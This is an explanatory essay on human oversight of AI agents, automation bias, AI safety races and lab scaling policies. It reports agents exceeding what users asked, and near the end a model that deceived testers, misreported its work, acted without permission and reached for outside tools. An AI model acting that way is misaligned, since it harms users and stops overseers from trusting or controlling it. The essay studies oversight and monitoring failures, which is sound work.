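| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

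Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later responses. But most testers missed the command even near the start, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they did so badly.

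Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not risking projects of their own, so developers working on their own code might do better. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In a separate test in March, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that the company's employees were using.

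The March tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 percent of them. These were harder than the planted commands because the danger often depended on whether a vague instruction, such as "clean up the PR", covered the agent's next action. Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The benefit of auto mode therefore depends on how carefully the user reviewed actions before switching.

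People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these seven. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many probably found helpful.

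### Automation bias in medicine

People may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions despite evidence against them, when they have plenty of time and have seen only a few suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

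Part of that gap comes from good advice helping people, so the gap overstates the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separated the two effects. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. Whether doctors gain overall depends on how often the system is right, and wrong suggestions were probably far more common in these experiments than they would be in a product that hospitals use.

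Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice.

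Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. The two sets were barely distinguishable statistically, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But this does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake, because if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what doctors would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike however much the doctors relied on it.

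### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Public officials both accept bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

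Green's larger objection is that the promise of human oversight lets institutions adopt flawed algorithms. When critics point out that an algorithm makes serious errors, an agency can reply that a person will check each decision. If that person can't reliably catch the errors, the algorithm is no safer, but the agency has answered its critics and can use the algorithm anyway. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. Green thinks that if the court doubted the score, it should have demanded a better one or kept it out of sentencing.

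Oversight also shifts blame away from the senior officials who chose the system, because the front-line employee who approved a bad decision is the easiest person to hold responsible. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when the public became concerned.

This could make human oversight backfire. Suppose an agency would reject an algorithm that makes 100 harmful errors a year if nobody checked it, but adopts it because staff will review its decisions. If they catch 30, the algorithm still causes 70 harmful errors that the agency would have avoided by rejecting it. But if officials working alone would have made 90 such errors, adopting the algorithm was an improvement. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so his argument is strongest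 against systems that are worse than the officials they advise. He also mentions a child welfare service in Pennsylvania where oversight worked fairly well, with staff overriding many of the algorithm's errors.

He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't propose removing the human reviewer. These requirements put the burden of proof on the institution, which has more power over the system than the employee does. The process would still depend on somebody reading the evidence critically, and a public body that has to approve dozens of long reports could also develop approval fatigue.

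### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Suppliers must make it possible for overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions giving overseers enough time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

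The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum. A second reviewer who knows that someone else has checked the match could be less careful, so the two checks may catch fewer errors than fully independent ones would.

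Green's evidence suggests that making people aware of automation bias will do little to reduce it, since studies have found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases each person reviews each day.

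Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody can measure what it achieves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the date at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so some of the government algorithms that Green is concerned about could run for several more years without meeting these requirements.

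### Asking fewer and better questions

One response to approval fatigue is to reduce the number of prompts, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted workspace that keeps it from damaging anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and a user who trusts it may stop checking whether it still covers the agent's work.

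Yan also tested standing rules. Before the simulated day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 percent among people who were asked about every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about.

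Setting rules may have made these participants feel protected and so less careful, which would be a form of risk compensation, though the experiment can't confirm this. The two-thirds figure partly reflects selection, because people who chose "never" did not see the requests that rule blocked. But the overall blocking rate, which includes actions stopped by "never" rules, was also lower. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

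In the same experiment, asking people fewer and more relevant questions did not make them refuse more often. For a third group, a model screened the actions first and passed on ten, including all seven that went beyond the task and that participants were supposed to stop. Participants approved 46 percent of those seven, slightly more than the 40 percent approved by people who were asked about every action.

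Asking people to approve a whole plan seems more promising than asking them to approve each request, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. But the difference may only mean that plans need changing more often. People could also treat an approved plan as permission for everything that follows. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents already said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

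### Letting software do the checking

Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue, but they may encourage people to give agents more work. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. In its experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode. If dangerous commands also rose by 25 percent, 145 would get past auto mode, which would cancel only about 4 percent of the benefit. Dangerous commands would have to rise to nearly eight times their current number to cancel all of it.

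That calculation compares auto mode with people who miss 86 percent of dangerous commands. A careful reviewer who catches nine in ten gains nothing by switching, and for that reviewer, giving the agent more work would add to the risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Green notes that automating part of a job can erode the skills needed for the rest, so people may be less able to review these changes after months of leaving routine checks to software. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so users may have to resume reviewing just when the work is difficult and they have stopped following it.

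Software can also advise human reviewers instead of replacing them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT, which made serious errors in its recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

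The signal probably helped because the doctors could use it to decide where to focus their effort. If they used it regularly, they might examine only the cases marked red, and a mistaken green signal could then be worse than no signal. A trial with six cases is too short to show whether that would happen.

### Time and authority to refuse

Careful review also takes time, and an employer has to pay for it. Someone who reviews 200 requests a day needs three hours and 20 minutes if each takes a minute, but only about 33 minutes if each takes ten seconds. The slower pace could use up much of the time the AI system was supposed to save. If managers base output targets on the faster pace, anyone who reviews carefully will look unproductive.

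How well people supervise an AI system depends on their incentives as well as their freedom to overrule it. American judges have as much authority as anyone who supervises an algorithm, and many use it to detain people the algorithm would release. A judge may expect more criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone who wouldn't have committed one. A programmer under a deadline has an incentive to approve an AI system's commands, because refusing one causes an immediate delay and approving it usually does no harm.

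Regulators sometimes judge whether oversight is real by how often people disagree with the system. Green cites guidance under which officials who agree with an algorithm too often may count as not making the decision at all. This gives officials an incentive to overrule a few cases at random to look independent. Planting errors in the system's output is a better test, because the organisation knows in advance which decisions the official should reject.

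## How competing AI developers respond to better safety methods

Companies that build AI systems also work to deadlines, and their rivals set many of them. A company that learns to make its models safer can offer the same model at less risk, or build a more capable model at the same risk as before, as a driver with better brakes may go faster. The company has more to gain than the driver, since a more capable model may win it a market. If a rival has learned the same method, the company may feel it has to build the more capable model to keep up.

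### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this choice in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values, and every company learns to use it, but some years later the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

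At any level of safety, a developer can reach only a certain level of performance, and going beyond it usually means accepting more risk. A better safety method lets the developer reach the same performance at lower risk. But it also makes it worth considering some very capable systems that used to be too dangerous to build. A developer that builds one of these is more likely to beat its rivals.

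The offset depends mainly on whether developers can still raise performance. If they can, they trade some of the extra safety for performance, and under strong competition they may trade all of it. If they have already reached a "performance boundary", where going further would be prohibitively expensive, they can't make this trade, so they keep all the extra safety and the offset is 0.

A company that cares little about safety is probably already building the most capable system it can, so a better safety method makes its product safer. A careful company has been limiting its system's capability to reduce risk, and a small improvement in safety methods may persuade it to limit capability less. Only a very large improvement is certain to reduce risk at a careful company, because the company will then be building the most capable system it can and have no further capability to add. Careless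 companies are still more dangerous, and they may not adopt a safety method that has any drawback for them.

In the model, a safety method can also backfire, but only if it works at every level of performance and the chance of winning depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The group adds that a safety improvement may move the boundary by encouraging researchers to develop technology that makes higher performance possible. Some of the benefit would then disappear, though probably less than when companies start far from the boundary.

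### An invented race

A small example shows where these results come from. Two equal developers compete for a fixed prize. One chooses performance *x* and the other chooses *y*. The developer that chose *x* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). It also has a disaster of its own with probability *x*/*k*, where *k* is the quality of safety methods, and a disaster costs it the prize. On average it can expect this share of the prize:

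*x*/(*x* + *y*) × (1 − *x*/*k*)

More performance makes the developer more likely to win and less likely to keep what it wins. Its best choice is where a little more performance would add as much through the better chance of winning as it would lose through the greater risk. When the two developers make the same choice, this means

(1 − *x*/*k*) / 4*x* = 1 / 2*k*

which gives *x* = *k*/3. The risk, *x*/*k*, is therefore one third whatever *k* is.

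Suppose *k* is 24, so each developer chooses 8, and better methods then raise *k* to 48. If both stayed at 8, the risk would fall from one third to one sixth. But a developer whose rival stayed at 8 would do best by going up to about 13. The rival reasons in the same way, and both end up at 16, where the risk is back to one third, so the offset is 1. Customers get a better product, but neither developer gains anything, because each still wins half the time.

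If nobody can build a system with performance above 8, doubling *k* halves the risk from one third to one sixth, and the offset is 0. If the limit is 12, raising *k* from 24 to 36 doesn't reduce the risk, because both developers increase performance from 8 to 12. The risk falls only when *k* rises above 36.

The full offset depends on three assumptions. The first is that better methods reduce risk by the same proportion at every level of performance. The second is that only the ratio between the two developers' performance levels affects who wins, so doubling both doesn't change either one's chances. The third is that added risk is the only downside of higher performance. The table shows what happens under other rules when *k* rises from 24 to 48.

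| Rules of the race | Performance | Risk for each developer | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 → 16 | 33% → 33% | 1 |
| Performance cannot exceed 8 | 8 → 8 | 33% → 17% | 0 |
| Each unit of performance costs 1/96 of the prize | 6 → 9.6 | 25% → 20% | 0.6 |
| Each unit of lead adds 1/32 to the chance of winning | 8 → 32 | 33% → 67% | 3 |

The last row shows a backfire. An extra unit of performance always raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount, but after the methods improve it adds only half as much risk, so both developers push performance much further. They are also worse off themselves, since each one's expected share of the prize falls from a third to a sixth.

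Real developers spend heavily on performance, so a partial offset seems the most natural guess, but the figure of 0.6 comes from a made-up cost. Nobody knows which formula best describes competition between AI companies.

The example also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If a disaster by either developer would prevent both from winning the prize, each would still choose *k*/3, because neither can reduce the other's risk. The chance of at least one disaster would be five in nine, if the two risks are independent. Both would be better off if they could agree to halve their performance, since each would still win half the time.

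### What people did in a simulated race

Researchers have built many models of AI races but have seldom tested how people behave in one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

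Playing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 90 percent in a nine-round race, the average length, someone who played Unsafe once had a 10 percent risk. Against a rival who always played Safe, playing Unsafe once would win them 100 instead of 50. So even players facing the highest maximum had a good reason to play Unsafe occasionally.

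The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered before the experiment. People did not play Unsafe significantly more or less often when the maximum risk was 60 percent than when it was 90 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The experiment's comparison between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent comes closest to testing the tradeoff model. A better safety method roughly amounts to lowering the maximum risk, and the model suggests that people should respond by playing Unsafe more often. The difference in play between the two levels was not statistically significant. If people really played the same way at both, they kept the whole benefit of the lower risk, but the result doesn't rule out a modest response. The researchers later added a 10 percent version, expecting a stronger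 contrast. Unsafe play appeared more common there, but the differences were not significant in the main regressions, which cover choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards.

The researchers chose the analyses behind the paper's title after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. When a player was level with their rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

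The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being further behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but the association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates associate being further behind with slightly less Unsafe play. The rules may also have encouraged people to gamble when they were behind, because setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so someone sure to lose had nothing to fear from playing Unsafe. A struggling AI company, however, can cause a disaster without winning anything.

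Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and they also warn that the link between one player's move and the next doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, the pattern is plausible. If developers mostly copy each other, a safety method could make one of them safer but have little effect on how fast the industry moves.

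### What recent models conclude about racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents the most detailed recent model. In it, three AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes their AI more capable. They compete to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

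In Gan's main scenario, three competing companies complete this stage in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 percent, would lower the chance only to 53.6 percent if they kept racing, so it would help much less than slowing down together.

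In this model, companies race because each wants to win and considers only the danger to itself. Gan estimates that the desire to win accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then worked out how much they must care about winning to do so. The model therefore provides no evidence of how hard real companies are racing. If the stage lasts less than about 13 months, no level of desire to win produces the assumed research share in the model. The common rule leaves out what customers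 would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies.

Gan's model is more useful for its explanation of why delay helps than for its numbers. In the model, delay helps because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. A method that halved the danger at every stage would also halve the danger that each month of delay avoids. Companies would then have less reason to wait and would presumably speed up, as in the tradeoff model.

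Gan also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk without slowing the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

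Competition also increases risk in other models, but under different conditions. Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing the same resources among more developers shifts spending towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh found in the same year that two firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. If they are right, a safety method could start a race by lowering the risk that had prevented it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that when computing power gets cheaper, developers may become safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power.

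The results depend heavily on such details, so *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related research that Trager worked on, advises readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies' actual behavior under competition is better evidence than their behavior in a model, although outsiders see only part of it. Anthropic has been unusually open about how its rivals affect its safety commitments. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company could not put the required safeguards in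 place in time, it would pause.

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

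Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had required, at a later stage, security strong enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model, but the new one made this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

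Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause.

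The argument that a developer must continue because its rivals would is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models. Every developer can make this argument at the same time, with Anthropic pointing to OpenAI and OpenAI pointing to Anthropic.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of a firm limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release a model whenever its own arguments satisfied it, though he gave it credit for saying so openly. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On reflection, they preferred an honest policy to a promise they had never expected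 Anthropic to keep.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and makes the following commitments about competitors. The first two apply only to models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
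|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close competitors can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
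| Close competitors have weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer |

Anthropic promises to delay when doing so is least likely to make it lose the race. It leaves the decision to its own judgement in a close race against careless rivals, the case that most worries the modellers.

This evidence shows that competition limits how much a company will promise to give up for safety, but not that better safety methods made Anthropic take more risk. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants researchers to reduce what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by using a safer method. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against weapons at a reasonable cost, and it kept them when it rewrote the policy. The commitments it dropped or weakened were those that could have required a long pause or very expensive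 security.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

Developers could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but competition law may stop them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

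*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees made the statement to ask governments for help.

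If the plaintiffs win, each company could still legally slow down alone, but companies could not agree to slow down together. Gan's model suggests that slowing down alone would achieve much less. The plaintiffs still have to prove that public statements of support amounted to an agreement, but companies may avoid discussing the subject while the case continues, even if they expect to win.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. His essay asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation, but President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

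### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies safer, if customers, employees or governments prefer a careful developer. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen something similar with customers and the media.

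Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, since it justifies building advanced AI to make it safer, but some independent evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar scaling policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such policies. A published policy doesn't necessarily make a model safer, but some companies also copied a specific safeguard, software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

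Companies are probably most willing to copy safeguards that are cheap. Anthropic, for example, promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it costs about the same or less. A company would need much larger rewards for safety to accept a long delay that its rivals avoid.

Suppose customers in the invented race discount each developer's performance by its risk of disaster when choosing what to buy, so that a system with a 25 percent risk counts for only three quarters of its performance. Each developer then chooses a risk of one quarter instead of one third. If a government instead fined a developer the value of the prize after any disaster, the risk would fall to one seventh. But under either measure, if performance has no limit, better safety methods would not reduce the risk further, because developers would keep using them to increase performance instead.

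Investors may reward caution too. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have liked the delay, but rumours had also spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and one morning's share price isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

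The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down without an agreement, at least for a while. It came during strong criticism from safety researchers, some of whom had left the company, so public pressure may have contributed. Amodei wants a rule requiring every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

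## Whether solving visible AI safety problems speeds up deployment

If a company is holding back a model because of a safety problem, solving that problem ends the delay. This is usually what everyone wants, but the model may have other problems that nobody at the company has noticed, and the public then gets it sooner with those problems still in it. Some AI safety researchers worry that part of their work could do harm in this way. This could happen even at a company with no rivals, though competition would add to the pressure to release.

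### Critch's warning about safety research

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. His clearest example is obedience, since an AI system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build a dangerous one. Programmers already use obedient systems to write code. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful model also gives true answers to people working on unsafe AI.

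Critch thought that safety advances nearly always speed up AI development. Companies want models that do what customers ask, so they quickly put any method that achieves this into their products and their own engineers' tools. He didn't conclude that researchers should stop, and he thought faster development could sometimes be safer, for example if a long wait would let a lot of spare computing power build up, which a later AI system could suddenly use. He wanted researchers to work out who will use their results, and how, before assuming the results will help.

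One reader replied that this depends on what "alignment" means. If an AI system obeys a tyrant and causes a catastrophe, one could say that alignment failed, or that it succeeded but didn't prevent the catastrophe. The reader preferred the second description. On that definition, research on obedience is still likely to help if AI that ignores people's wishes is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people.

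Suppose powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of escaping human control and a 5 percent chance of obeying someone who uses it to cause a disaster. A method that halves the chance of escape and doubles the chance of misuse lowers the total risk from 25 to 20 percent. If both chances had started at 10 percent, the same method would have raised the total from 20 to 25 percent.

This reply doesn't refute Critch's claim, which was only that a safety method isn't guaranteed to help. But a researcher can't tell from his examples which work to avoid. That requires estimating how people will respond to a particular advance, and Critch said he had no simple method to offer.

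### Dai's argument about legible problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) that work on legible problems is likely to backfire. A problem is legible if company leaders and government officials can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem seems unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without solving them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

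Dai suggested that the most legible problems for most AI companies include models that say they want humanity to die out or that help terrorists build biological weapons. He gave no examples of hidden problems in the original post, because most readers would not understand them or would deny that they were real. One possible example from the discussion below the post is that if people can correct a powerful AI system after building it, somebody has to decide when to correct it and according to whose values.

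Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as researchers solve the visible problem, in year 6, and researchers will solve a hidden problem in year 10. People then live with the hidden problem for four years. If extra work solves the visible problem in year 4, deployment also moves to year 4, and people live with the hidden problem for six years. The table shows other possibilities.

| What happens | Deployment | Years exposed to the legible problem | Years exposed to the hidden problem |
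|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait, no extra work | Year 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaders wait, extra work | Year 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaders wait, and the extra work also leads to a solution of the hidden problem in year 7 | Year 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaders learn of the hidden problem and wait for that too | Year 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaders deploy in year 3 regardless, no extra work | Year 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Leaders deploy in year 3 regardless, extra work | Year 3 | 1 | 7 |

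If leaders really do wait until the legible problem is solved, the extra work gives people two more years of using the system. It prevents no harm from that problem, because nobody would have deployed the system while the problem was unsolved. Dai considered only existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future, so he left out the benefits those two years might bring in medicine or anything else.

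The table also shows why Dai thinks making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Leaders who understand the problem will hold the system back until someone solves it. He adds that if other problems remain hidden, research on this one can become harmful as soon as leaders recognise it, and that researchers should then try to move on.

Researchers who follow this advice could miss the most productive years of work on a problem. A reader of Dai's post pointed out that problems often become easier to solve when they become legible, because researchers can finally demonstrate and test them on real models. Another reader said that problems often become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to get leaders to take it seriously.

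Another objection is that many of the hidden problems can wait. If people can correct the first very powerful systems, humanity could settle the difficult moral questions later, and the six years of exposure might do little lasting harm. Dai's argument is strongest for problems that people can't undo, such as a system that resists correction or a small group that uses AI to take permanent control.

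### Whether leaders wait

The argument also assumes that decision-makers will hold back an AI system while a safety problem they recognise remains unsolved. One of Dai's readers called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others thought that leaders under competitive pressure would release a system even if someone showed them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, or would avoid noticing the problem.

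Dai replied to one of these critics that his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by those likely to delay deployment. This version is almost true by definition, since solving a problem that is delaying a release brings the release forward, but it may apply to few cases. How much it matters depends on how many such problems there are and how long each one delays a release.

Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to release the model, which was meant to do more complex work with less human help, in October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*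 (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

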